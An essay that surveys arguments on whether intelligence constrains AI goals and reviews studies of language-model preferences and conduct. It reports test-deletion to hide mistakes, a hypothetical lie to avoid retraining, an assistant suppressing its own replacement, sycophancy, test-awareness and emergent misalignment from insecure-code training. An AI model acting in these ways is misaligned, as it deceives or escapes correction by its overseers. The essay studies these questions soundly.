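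This is a good answer to anyone who thinks reason alone makes goals converge, but Land was also making a claim about competition. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) develops that claim. A paperclip maximizer has to keep track of what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, and it has to resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. A rival that wants only more intelligence and more options does not have to do either.

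A small handicap matters more the longer the competition lasts. It made little difference in Christiano's model of a single race. But suppose two kinds of AI start out equally common, and one makes 1 percent fewer copies of itself in each generation. After 500 generations, that kind will account for less than 1 percent of the total.

But competition doesn't always favour intelligence. A commenter on the essay pointed out that ants are very successful because they suit their surroundings, and that swarms of simple AIs that copied themselves quickly might beat a few brilliant ones. In a discussion of *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, another reader imagined a world consisting only of repeated dealings in which each side could cooperate or cheat. Agents there might converge on cooperation. In both cases, the goals that win depend on the environment.

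Competition might also end early if one AI gained control of everything while it still had a silly goal, and then prevented any rival from appearing. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that this is a serious objection, but replies that staying in control would take a great deal of intelligence, because the AI would have to repair itself, watch for new threats and police its descendants. However, an AI could use its intelligence for all of this and still want only paperclips. The essay also names results that would count against its view, such as agents with narrow, rigid goals regularly beating agents that pursue intelligence in complex environments.

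### Goals that drift

Taylor's own position, the "obliqueness thesis", is that intelligence changes an agent's goals without making all agents' goals converge. She also denies that an agent divides neatly into beliefs, which improve as it learns, and values, which stay fixed. Some parts of a mind behave partly like beliefs and partly like values. She argues against strong orthogonality, which she considers more useful for forecasting than the claim that strange agents are merely possible.

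One of Taylor's arguments begins with the fact that no real agent can calculate the expected utility of every possible action in a complicated world. Agents use shortcuts instead, and their preferences are often inconsistent. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. If he will pay a penny to swap any drink for one he prefers, a trader can sell him three swaps that return him to his original drink, three pennies poorer. A more intelligent man would notice and stop. Taylor concludes that inconsistent preferences fit more naturally with low intelligence, and a coherent utility function with high intelligence.

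The argument about muddled preferences is probably right, but consistency is a weak requirement. An agent can consistently want as many paperclips as possible, or as few as possible. The argument therefore gives us a reason to expect intelligent agents to have consistent goals, but not any particular goal.

A stronger argument concerns *ontology*, an agent's account of what kinds of things exist. Suppose an eighteenth-century chemist built an AI to collect as much "caloric" as possible, the invisible fluid that many people then thought heat was made of. The AI eventually learns that there is no such fluid. It could decide to maximise temperature instead, or total heat energy. Lighting fires had increased both, but a cold lake contains far more heat energy than a cup of boiling water. The AI now has to choose between the two, and its original goal doesn't determine which.

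Taylor argues that more intelligent agents tend to have more realistic ontologies, so an agent's intelligence affects which goals it can have. Researchers at MIRI have looked for ways to translate an old goal into a new theory of the world, but she finds the results unsatisfying and doubts that a good general solution exists. Human Iterations' *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) had already made a similar argument, that some utility functions don't correspond to anything in real physics and a mind with one would certainly fail to achieve its aims.

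A defender of orthogonality could say that the AI's real goal never changed. In a discussion of *Which values are stable under ontology*, a reader considers someone who values faith in God and then stops believing that God exists. Perhaps she really valued something that came with faith, such as a sense of spiritual purpose, and now pursues it directly, or perhaps she cared most about having an accurate picture of reality. Either explanation could be true of a person, who has many other values. The caloric AI has only one goal, so it has no underlying preference of this kind unless something in its design already favoured temperature or energy.

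Paperclips are an easier case. We know that chairs are made of atoms and can still count chairs, and a superintelligence could presumably still count paperclips. Taylor suggests only that paperclips would become a less natural thing to care about as an agent's understanding grew.

She also thinks that some goals suit a particular mind because they reuse its parts. In the earlier example of strong orthogonality, a paperclip goal added a thousand bits to the length of a planner. Suppose that a goal of producing mathematical proofs would also take a thousand bits from scratch, but the planner already contains the concept of a proof because it needs it for planning. Adding the goal might then take only 50 bits. Strong orthogonality requires the lengths of the intelligence and the goal to add up, and in this case they don't. The paperclip goal still takes a thousand bits, so it is no harder to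 build than before, but it is now less likely than the proof goal in a random draw.

### How reflection revises values

Thinking can also change values when it shows people that they have been treating similar things differently. Taylor's examples include attitudes to risk. Suppose a woman would refuse an even bet to lose $100 or win $110, however rich or poor she was. If she maximises expected utility and each extra dollar matters less to her than the last, she must also refuse an even bet that risks $2,000, no matter how much she could win. Few people want to accept that, so someone who works it out may start taking the small bet.

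Similarly, a man might care whether his future body contains the same atoms, and then learn that carbon atoms of the same kind are physically indistinguishable. Taylor doesn't endorse every argument of this sort, but she observes that they are more popular among people who have thought about the issues for longer, and she expects a superintelligence to find many more.

Her observation is weak evidence, because people who enjoy these arguments are also more likely to keep thinking about them. The deeper values may also stay the same. The woman may always have wanted her choices to be consistent, and changed her betting for that reason. Similarly, one participant in an online debate about Land said that thinking had changed some of his values, but usually in ways he approved of based on his more abstract and stable values.

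Taylor doubts that human brains contain a fixed set of underlying values. People acquire many of the values they act on through language, and reading moral philosophy can change how they live. A person may even switch from describing kindness as a means to happiness to describing happiness as a means to kindness, while behaving much as before. If she is right, it is unclear where a person belongs on the goals axis of Bostrom's graph.

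### Logical induction

Taylor's most technical argument uses *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The method simulates a betting market. More and more computer programs join as traders, a theorem prover gradually settles the bets, and the prices serve as probabilities. For example, the price of a bet that a very large number is prime might be 0.1 until the theorem prover settles it, and then move to 0 or 1.

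The mathematician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor disprovable, so the theorem prover can never settle them. The market can end up giving such a statement almost any probability, so two logical inductors needn't agree about it however long they run. Taylor counts this as evidence against diagonality.

These leftover opinions are hard to treat as the fixed, value-like part of a mind, because nobody can generally tell in advance which statements will turn out to be unprovable, and because the probabilities of these statements change as the market makes them consistent with one another. The opinions therefore neither converge on a single answer nor stay where they began, which is what Taylor means by "oblique". She expects that if we added a symbol for utility to the system, opinions about it would drift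 in the same way.

The argument shows that the logical inductor, one of the best models of limited reasoning, has no separate component for values. That isn't very surprising, since its inventors designed it to model beliefs. Somebody could still use a logical inductor to estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce, and then always choose the plan with the highest estimate. The estimates would change as the inductor learned, but the instruction to maximise paperclips wouldn't. Taylor's best reply is that the system would encounter odd objects that might or might not be paperclips, and its judgements about them would gradually change.

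### Same choices, different beliefs

Her argument from "belief-value duality" is easier to check. A farmer, Ann, thinks that a wet season and a dry one are equally likely. Her utilities for three plans are:

| Plan | Wet season | Dry season | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant rice | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Plant wheat | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Plant nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Ann plants wheat. Her neighbour Ben thinks that the chance of a wet season is 2/3, but everything that happens in a wet season matters half as much to him as it does to Ann:

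| Plan | Wet season | Dry season | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant rice | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Plant wheat | 2 | 10 | 4⅔ |
| Plant nothing | 1 | 2 | 1⅓ |

Each of Ben's expected utilities is two-thirds of Ann's, so he ranks the plans in the same order. This holds for any list of plans. If a plan has utility *a* in a wet season and *b* in a dry one, Ann's score is ½*a* + ½*b*, and Ben's is ⅔ × ½*a* + ⅓*b*, which equals ⅓*a* + ⅓*b*.

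We can't tell Ann and Ben apart by offering them bets on the weather, because Ben also cares half as much about winnings he receives in a wet season. A weather forecast doesn't help either. If they agree about how reliable it is, it changes their odds by the same factor, and they still make the same choices. More generally, an agent's behaviour won't change if we multiply its probability for any possible world by some positive number, divide its utilities in that world by the same number, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

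We can shift an agent's beliefs and values in this way only if its utility may depend on the world as well as on what the agent gets. Ben, for example, has to value the same ten sacks of wheat half as much after a wet season. The farmers' own choices also must not affect the season.

Taylor argues that strong orthogonality is unlikely to hold for beliefs, since intelligence obviously improves them. She thinks it is unlikely to hold for values either, because the same behaviour can reflect different combinations of beliefs and values.

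Because of the duality, we can't tell from behaviour alone which part of an agent is belief and which part is value, but the agent may still have distinct beliefs and values. Ann and Ben might honestly hold quite different opinions about the weather, and an engineer who built an AI like Ben might be able to read its probabilities directly. The duality also doesn't show that learning changes anyone's values, since Ann and Ben both change their beliefs and keep their utilities when they hear the forecast.

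Taylor anticipates the objection that intelligence changes only the beliefs an agent derives from evidence, not its utilities or starting probabilities. She replies that this assumes we can separate what changes on reflection from what doesn't, which she doubts. Her doubt rests on the other arguments, and she considers this reply weaker than her argument about limited agents.

The duality exposes an oddity in Yudkowsky's story of the alien who pays for paperclips. The story replaces a strange desire for paperclips with an ordinary desire for wealth and a strange belief about how to get it. Taylor points out that intelligent people would keep revising that belief. They would ask whether the alien was honest, what it would accept as a paperclip, and whether another alien might pay more.

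### Does alignment still matter if goals drift?

If Land is right, there may be little point in choosing an AI's goals, because every sufficiently intelligent AI will end up with the same ones. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to discussions of AI risk, replied to Taylor that this doesn't follow from her view. If different superintelligences can end up with different values, and only some of those are ones people have or ought to have, then alignment is as important as ever. He thought Taylor was, for practical purposes, much closer to Yudkowsky than to Land.

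Dai's reply seems right. Taylor herself compares the situation to steering a boat in a current, where a sailor must both allow for the current and keep steering to reach the harbour. Her very rough guess is that the relation between intelligence and values is only 3 degrees away from Land's diagonal, though she admits she isn't sure what such an angle would measure. Even if intelligence constrained values that strongly, the remaining freedom could determine whether there are people in the future.

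Drift makes the task harder because developers would have to give an AI good goals at the start and also have some idea of what those goals would become as it grew more intelligent. Dai noted that Yudkowsky had recognised similar complications early on. Yudkowsky had proposed aiming an AI at what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, which allows for human values to change too.

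### Agents without goals

Land and Taylor both assume that an intelligent agent has goals. Grietzer disagrees in The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* (2026), arguing that rational people don't have goals and that rational AIs shouldn't either. On this view, people act rationally when they take part well in practices such as mathematics, friendship or art. The idea comes from virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle that puts good character and a flourishing life ahead of rules or results.

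Grietzer's main example is the mathematician Terence Tao's account of good mathematics. A good proof may be elegant or surprising, but the best work also builds on earlier work and leads to more good mathematics. It would be artificial to ask whether a mathematician wants the proof for its own sake or for the sake of later proofs. Grietzer sums up the pattern as "promote x x-ingly", meaning that a mathematician promotes mathematics by doing it well, and a kind person promotes kindness by being kind.

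How an AI values honesty is supposed to make a difference to safety. Suppose an AI wants to maximise the total honesty in its lifetime. It might tell one enormous lie to stop people from retraining it, because it expects to make a million honest statements afterwards. Grietzer suggests that the AI instead score each action mainly on how honest the action itself is, and add a smaller score, with a lower limit, for how much future honesty it leads to.

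For example, let an action earn up to 10 points for its own honesty and up to 3 for its effect on future honesty:

| Action | Honesty now | Future honesty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the enormous lie | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Give a blunt, complete answer | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Leave out a minor detail to keep a frank conversation going | 9 | 3 | 12 |

The AI will make a small sacrifice of honesty for a large future gain, but no future gain can make the lie worthwhile.

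The rule depends on what counts as part of a practice. An AI mathematician that cares only about promoting mathematics mathematically has no reason to bribe journal editors. But it needs computing power, and Grietzer asks whether harvesting the Earth for it would count as doing mathematics. A marriage counsellor AI on Mars might be perfectly considerate to its clients and still dismantle the Earth to serve them better. Grietzer answers that an AI also needs virtues that apply to everything it does, such as kindness and respect. That may well be correct, but developers would then have to teach an AI what kindness requires in every situation, which is much of the original problem.

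Grietzer also argues that this way of reasoning is natural, meaning that it is stable and fairly easy for an AI to learn. For instance, acting kindly can strengthen the habit of kindness, whereas a secret police set up to protect democracy might take over the government. A reader of The Gradient's newsletter objected that Grietzer never asks what is natural for a machine. If a machine's nature is to optimise, the formula would become something like "optimise optimisation optimally", which would be a weak safeguard.

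The essay does not refute weak orthogonality. Grietzer accepts that single-minded optimisers may also be a natural kind of agent, and concedes in a note that one can still describe an agent devoted to a practice as maximising expected utility, though with an odd-looking utility function. The essay is a better challenge to strong orthogonality. If AIs that promote kindness kindly are easier to train and more stable than AIs that maximise kindness by any means, then some combinations of intelligence and motivation are harder to build or maintain than others. Grietzer supports the claim about kindness mainly by reflecting on human practices, so whether it is true of AIs remains an open question.

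*Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) proposes the opposite design, which leaves the optimiser as it is and adds a separate layer to decide whether the optimiser should pursue a goal at all. In one of the paper's examples, a programmer tells an AI agent to clean up a codebase, and the agent deletes the tests that would have revealed its mistakes. Chang considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would avoid such damage anyway, because irreversible losses get in the way of almost any goal. Part of Chang's reply is that if intelligence implied wisdom, the orthogonality thesis would be false, but this won't persuade anyone who already doubts the thesis.

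### Minds that evolved

Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, published in August 2026, bases its case against orthogonality on how intelligence arose in living things. An animal that spits out a bitter berry is using an inherited warning about poison. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms "vicarious selectors" because they reject a dangerous action before natural selection eliminates the animal. Heylighen argues that perception works similarly. Vision focuses on dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the background, so an animal's knowledge of the world already reflects what it needs.

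Heylighen thinks that any intelligence that has to deal with the real world needs values. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, which makes roughly 4 × 10^88 possible sequences over 60 turns, more than any computer could examine. Outside chess, the number of possible actions has no such limit. An agent that tried to build a neutral picture of everything before applying its values would never act. This is the *frame problem*, and he thinks values solve it by telling the agent what is relevant.

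This is a good argument that intelligence needs values of some kind, but it doesn't show that it needs humane ones. Chess programs avoid searching all those sequences by learning which positions are promising. What counts as promising depends on the aim. A program for the variant of chess in which players try to lose all their pieces would learn to notice different things, and could become just as good at its own game. A paperclip AI could likewise learn to notice whatever is relevant to making paperclips.

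Heylighen separately argues that language models learn facts and values together from human writing, and choose each step of an answer because it is a plausible continuation. He puts the probability that such a model would suggest using human flesh, if asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible, at zero. That seems too confident, because the attack on Hugging Face showed that a model can take steps it has learned people would object to.

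Even if language models absorb human values, intelligence may not be the reason. A small model and a large one trained on the same texts could both absorb them. As in the imaginary country B, most AIs would then have good goals, but those goals would be statistically independent of intelligence. Heylighen cites research in which models that reason better also seem to reason better about moral questions, but skill at moral reasoning is different from motivation to act on it.

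He accepts that a misguided company might force an AI to maximise a single quantity, but he expects such an AI to be inflexible and therefore less intelligent. This directly challenges strong orthogonality. It also challenges weak orthogonality if no amount of effort could overcome the handicap. He argues that to remove every obstacle to making paperclips, the AI would have to plan for an endless list of problems, such as hurricanes, termites, software bugs and nesting birds. But people complete large projects without listing everything that could go wrong, and an AI could also deal with the most likely obstacles first and the others as they came up.

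Heylighen and Land both reason from natural selection, yet they expect nearly opposite results. Land expects competition to produce AIs that seek power and intelligence for their own sake. Heylighen replies, in effect, that AI systems don't have to find food or fight off rivals, and that users select them for being useful, which makes them submissive if anything. This reasonably describes a chatbot that people can replace when it displeases them. If AIs began to copy themselves and compete for computing power without human customers, selection would be much more like the kind Land had in mind.

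## What trained models show about capability and goals

Today's language models are far less powerful than the AIs Land and Heylighen had in mind, but they vary enough in ability for researchers to check whether models with different abilities also have different apparent goals. No such experiment can refute weak orthogonality, because a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer might still be possible even if every model so far had turned out kind.

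Experiments can test statistical independence, the claim that knowing how capable a model is doesn't help us predict its goals. The results apply only to models built the way companies build them now, since engineers could make different choices that produce a different pattern, as in the imaginary countries A and B.

Researchers measure capability with exams such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Goals are harder to measure. In most studies, researchers have a model choose between two options many times and rank the options from its choices. Here, "prefers" means only that a model picks one option more often than the other.

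### Asking for preferences

The best-known attempt is *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They compiled 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot, and showed pairs of them to 23 language models. Each model had to choose the state of the world it would prefer by answering only "A" or "B". Some models favour an option because of its position, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

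They then fitted a utility function to the choices. It gives each outcome a bell curve instead of a single number, which allows for some inconsistency:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((mean utility of x − mean utility of y) ÷ √(variance of x + variance of y))

The function Φ turns the gap between the two outcomes into a probability. If a parrot has a mean utility of 2 and a kayak has a mean of 1, each with a variance of 0.5, the gap is 1 and the model should choose the parrot about 84 percent of the time. A model's preferences are more coherent the better one set of curves predicts all of its choices.

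Larger models had more coherent preferences. The researchers checked for cycles, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 percent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

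These results support Taylor's suggestion that coherent preferences go with high intelligence. Some of the models' preferences were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. This resembles Bostrom's instrumental goal of keeping one's final goals intact, although Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show current models actively resisting changes.

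*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the country comparison on GPT-4o, using two rating scales. On a four-point scale, where the model had to favour one side, it again valued some countries' people above others'. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose the middle for every pair of the eleven countries. The paper concludes that a model's answers depend heavily on how researchers ask.

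Mazeika and colleagues could reply that a model with no preference should choose at random when forced, and random choices don't produce a stable ranking. GPT-4o does seem to have a slight leaning. But the leaning disappeared once the model could treat the countries equally, so it is poor evidence that GPT-4o would sacrifice ten Americans in a real emergency. The original question is also ambiguous, because a model might interpret it as being about which news would be more welcome rather than whom to save.

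In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested models' preferences about what happens to them. In their game, a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and scores that many points, but picking 3 also brings a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or reduced computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. A model that prefers not to be deleted should give up the extra point once the threat is severe enough. The study used five penalties and one reward, free time, which the model got by picking 2.

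The researchers ran each version 550 times on each of eight models, giving 48 combinations of model and consequence. They found no detectable trade-off in 26 of the combinations and a coherent one in only 5, or about 10 percent. (The paper's introduction gives a figure of 8.3 percent and mentions seven models.)

This result does not necessarily contradict *Utility Engineering*, because the two studies tested different things. A model can rank parrots and kayaks consistently without giving up points to avoid deletion. The game's instructions also told the model to maximise its points, so a model that always picked 3 may have been following them, which is consistent behaviour. Still, a model with a strong goal of surviving should have given up points to avoid deletion in this game, and few of the combinations showed that behaviour.

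### From choosing to doing

Pursuing a final goal takes more than answering "A" when asked to choose between outcomes. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They first fitted utilities for seven models, much as Mazeika and colleagues had. The utilities predicted about 94 percent of the choices held back for checking.

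The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt promised that if an entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. A panel of three language models compared the entries without seeing the promises. Zhou and Ackerman also varied the prompts in other ways, to check that the models could do better or worse and that the judges would notice:

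| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|---|
| Winning funds an outcome the model ranks high | Winning funds an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to make a strong effort | Doesn't | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Winning funds something harmful | Mentions no sponsor | 40.5% |

The prospect of an outcome the models ranked highly had no effect on their writing distinguishable from chance (first row), although they could write better when the prompt urged them to. The models may have doubted the sponsor, but they weren't simply ignoring the promise, because harmful causes did make their work worse. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a preference motivates a model in other settings. This seriously weakens the case for calling the fitted utilities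 goals.

In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models' answers to a values questionnaire had an average correlation of only 0.32 with their choices in realistic dilemmas. Human participants were not much more consistent, with a correlation of 0.41. *Mind the Gap* (2026) says that this difference between stated preferences and behaviour has led researchers to study what models choose in detailed scenarios, though many of these choices are still hypothetical.

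Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made the choices less hypothetical by requiring 20 models to start the tasks they picked. For example, a model might choose between alphabetizing 20 words and alphabetizing 40. Models were more likely to choose the shorter version for tedious work than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors, even when both kinds required the same amount of text. This difference was larger in more capable models.

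The models also nearly always preferred abstract, reflective questions to questions that real people had asked online. The abstract questions resembled the topics the models chose when free to write about anything. They avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would probably not want to hear. Wang and colleagues argue that developers probably did not train the models to dislike tedious work on purpose, because much of the work customers want to hand over is tedious. If so, training can produce a preference that nobody intended, though disliking tedious work is very different from wanting to control the world.

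More capable models again had more coherent preferences over questions. The correlation between a model's score on a capability index and its rate of cycles was −0.67. But some weaker models often picked an option because it came first or second, which can create cycles. Without the six models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60, and a rank-based version of the test was no longer statistically significant. For professional tasks, a similar exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25. Wang and colleagues prefer the full results because choosing by position is incoherent whatever its cause. That is reasonable, but part of the trend may then reflect weaker models' trouble with the test format rather than stronger models acquiring goals.

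A model that lacks a goal is also hard to distinguish from one that lacks the ability to reach it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had one model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through a grid to a target square. It made more mistakes in larger and more cluttered grids. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the target made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to a familiar layout.

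When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the target. With the door gone but the key still there, it picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs. In another version, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key about 67 percent of the time.

This is a small test of the claim in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a model trained on most areas of human knowledge is unlikely to collect keys for their own sake. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes picked up a key when there was no door, though it could probably have explained that the key was useless. It still reached the target in 98.9 percent of the runs without a door, so the key was more a distraction than a competing goal.

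Arghal and colleagues also decoded a rough map of the grid and some of the model's planned moves from its internal activity. Decoding this information could help researchers tell whether a model failed because it was heading for the wrong place or because its map of the grid was wrong.

### Do capable models want the same things?

Land would expect more intelligent agents to have more similar goals, and some studies have found similarities among capable models. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities, as measured by cosine similarity. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, ten advanced models, some of them Chinese, faced 3,000 dilemmas, and the correlation between any two models' choices was at least 0.99.

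The agreement was weaker for professional tasks. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the typical correlation between two models' rankings was about 0.5 to 0.6 for these tasks, compared with 0.79 for types of question, and a few pairs hardly agreed at all. When the researchers let the models write essays about anything they liked, 84 percent of the 400 essays were contemplative in tone. When the models had free time with a computer and a web browser, their interests diverged. Some drew mathematical patterns, for example, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

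The preferences that models share don't look much like the pursuit of power that Land predicted, either. In *Utility Engineering*, larger models showed a stronger preference than smaller ones against gaining power through coercion, and their preference for other kinds of power didn't change with size. But developers train models to give such answers, so the finding may be weak evidence of what intelligence does by itself.

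*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison with humans. It put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared their answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey on ten values, such as power, tradition and self-direction. Advanced models formed a tight cluster outside the human range. Most models were further from the country most similar to them than the two most different countries were from each other.

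*Knowing But Not Doing* seems to show the opposite, because its models' choices correlated at 0.99 with those of 47 human participants. The difference may be partly because correlation ignores shifts, so a model could rate every value two points higher than people do and still correlate perfectly with them. Zhang and colleagues instead measured distance, and about 92 percent of the gap they found came from a difference in average values. Averaging the 47 participants' answers also hides how much they disagreed with one another.

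Similar training could explain why models agree on values, even if intelligence doesn't lead to those values. Mazeika and colleagues suspect shared training data, since most developers use much of the same text from the internet. Zhang and colleagues attribute the agreement to the later training that makes models controllable and polite. We would need to rule out both explanations before concluding that models agree because they are intelligent.

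These explanations are hard to separate because larger models have usually been trained on more of the same text, and the companies that build the most capable models also do a lot of later training. To separate them, researchers would need equally capable models trained on different texts or towards different values. It would also help to compare each model with its base model, the version before later training, but Wang and colleagues had no access to base models. Without these comparisons, the similarity could come from how the AI industry trains its models and have little to do with intelligence.

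### Does good conduct come with capability?

In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues, in *Safetywashing*, asked whether tests of AI safety measured anything other than capability. They combined results from 12 standard capability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models, then correlated it with the models' results on safety tests. They scored every test so that higher meant safer:

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
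|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that suit human preferences | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users vote for | 0.62 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The correlation between students' maths scores on the two main American college entrance exams is also about 0.82, so two of the tests of alignment and ethics were measuring almost the same thing as the capability tests. Ren and colleagues worried that a company could make a model smarter and advertise the higher scores as progress on safety, which they called "safetywashing".

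The table also shows that more capable models knew more about ethics but behaved worse on the two tests of conduct. The MACHIAVELLI result deserves less weight, because scores on that test varied little between models. The sycophancy result was almost the same in base models, at −0.66, so post-training can't be the whole explanation. These models are now old, and the correlations may be different in current ones.

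Newer studies don't repeat that comparison, but they give little support to the idea that good conduct comes with capability. Wang and colleagues found that all 20 models they tested strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. They interpret this as a hidden form of sycophancy, in which a model no longer flatters people but chooses a different question when the truth would disappoint them.

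Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, studied what makes models do things people wouldn't approve of. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. In one, an assistant sorting messages for a chief executive could suppress a recommendation to discontinue it. Models did such things so rarely in the first versions that the team had to redesign the scenarios to produce enough cases to study.

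They then varied 12 features of the scenarios and collected more than 600,000 samples. Six features, such as whether the model faces replacement or whether anyone will review its actions, were "strategic", meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal. The other six, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant text, should not matter to such an agent. If more capable models were turning into the power-seekers that Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis describes, the strategic features should influence them more.

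The two groups of features explained the bad behaviour about equally well, and the researchers found no trend with capability in either direction. More capable models responded more to a conflict between their goals and those of the people around them, though individual models varied a lot. The study was designed to find what changes the rate of bad behaviour, so it doesn't establish whether more capable models behave badly more often.

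*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* is more hopeful and expects models that understand morality to avoid extreme mistakes about goals. It discusses Stuart Russell's story of an AI that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours to test drugs on them. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. That is reassuring about what the model knows, but the 2024 correlations suggest that better moral knowledge can accompany worse conduct.

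The choice of which models to release may also distort the evidence. If companies withhold capable models that behave badly, outside researchers mostly study the ones that behaved well enough to release. Capability and good conduct could then appear correlated among public models even if they aren't among all trained models.

Models that recognise tests cause a similar difficulty. If more capable models are better at noticing tests, their results could improve even if their goals stayed the same. Wang and colleagues reply that their models had to do the work they chose, and that most of the choices had no obviously right answer. This is a good defence of their experiment, which was about alphabetical lists, but it helps less with tests of misconduct, where the right answer is usually easy to guess. In *Propensity Inference*, whether a human would review the model's actions was not among the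 four features with the largest effects, but a model that suspects a test may assume that somebody is watching, whatever the scenario says.

### Changing one model's goals

Comparing different models leaves some doubt about which difference matters, so another approach is to retrain a single model and see what else about it changes. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models began to behave badly on questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

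The result suggests that a model's goals are linked, since rewarding one bad habit in training also changed the model's other conduct. This may be because models learn from human writing which traits usually go together. Someone who hides flaws in other people's software is probably not very honest in general, so the easiest way for a model to imitate that person may be to become less honest.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) investigated why the damage is broad but affects some questions much more than others. They tried different schedules for one narrow training task but found no strong example of a model that had learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. The model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. The training also changed this activity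 in similar ways for the training examples and the unrelated questions, as one would expect if both depended on some of the same internal features.

Bundling is a problem for anyone who extends strong orthogonality to current training methods. Suppose a security teacher wants an assistant that writes flawed code for exercises but is honest about everything else. Training it to write flawed code may undermine its honesty, so the combination is harder to produce than its description suggests. Weak orthogonality isn't affected, because more careful training might still produce such an assistant.

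Emergent misalignment is also evidence against the expectation that capable models will stay good. The models had already learned a lot about the world, including what people consider right and wrong, yet a little further training on a narrow task was enough to make them misaligned. On Bostrom's graph, this is roughly a move along the goals axis with intelligence held constant, though the retraining may have changed the models' abilities too.

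Retraining can also improve a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly, using profiles drawn from US census data, and trained a model to match the assembly's preferences. The model became less politically biased, including in situations the training hadn't covered.

It isn't clear that either kind of retraining gives a model a new final goal. A paperclip maximizer would choose paperclips whenever it could, but a model with emergent misalignment answers some questions badly and others normally, which looks more like a change of character than a single new goal.

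## Whether aiming an AI can be separated from choosing its values

Retraining can change a model's apparent goals for better or worse, so developers might one day have a method for giving an AI any goal. They could then perfect the method before choosing the goals.

The claim that aiming an AI can be separated from choosing its values is different from the orthogonality thesis, though both are about independence. Bostrom's thesis is that a brilliant paperclip maximizer and a brilliant philanthropist are both possible. That could be true even if the methods people had for building an AI could produce only one of them.

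### The case for learning to aim first

Arbital uses "value" as a placeholder for whatever the speaker ultimately wants from advanced AI, or whatever a project might adopt after further discussion. One person might want human flourishing, and another might want an AI that mostly leaves people alone but protects them from other AIs. Arbital argues that engineers would face largely the same technical problems in both cases. For example, they would need to know whether the AI had really adopted the goal or was only pretending.

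*The ambiguity of "human values" is a feature, not a bug*, a forum post, adds a practical reason to put off choosing an AI's values. Newcomers tend to start by arguing about which values it should have, with suggestions such as love or the Bible. The post compares them to a committee planning a nuclear power plant that spends most of its time on the colour of the bicycle shed, because everyone feels qualified to discuss that. On this view, nearly the whole problem is understanding how minds work and how to point one reliably at anything.

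*"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* proposes separate names for the two jobs. "Aimability" means getting an AI to do what its creator, owner or user intends, whether that is good or bad. "Goalcraft" means working out which goals would lead to the best outcomes. The essay compares them to designing a car engine and a satellite navigator, which different engineers can do without knowing much about each other's work.

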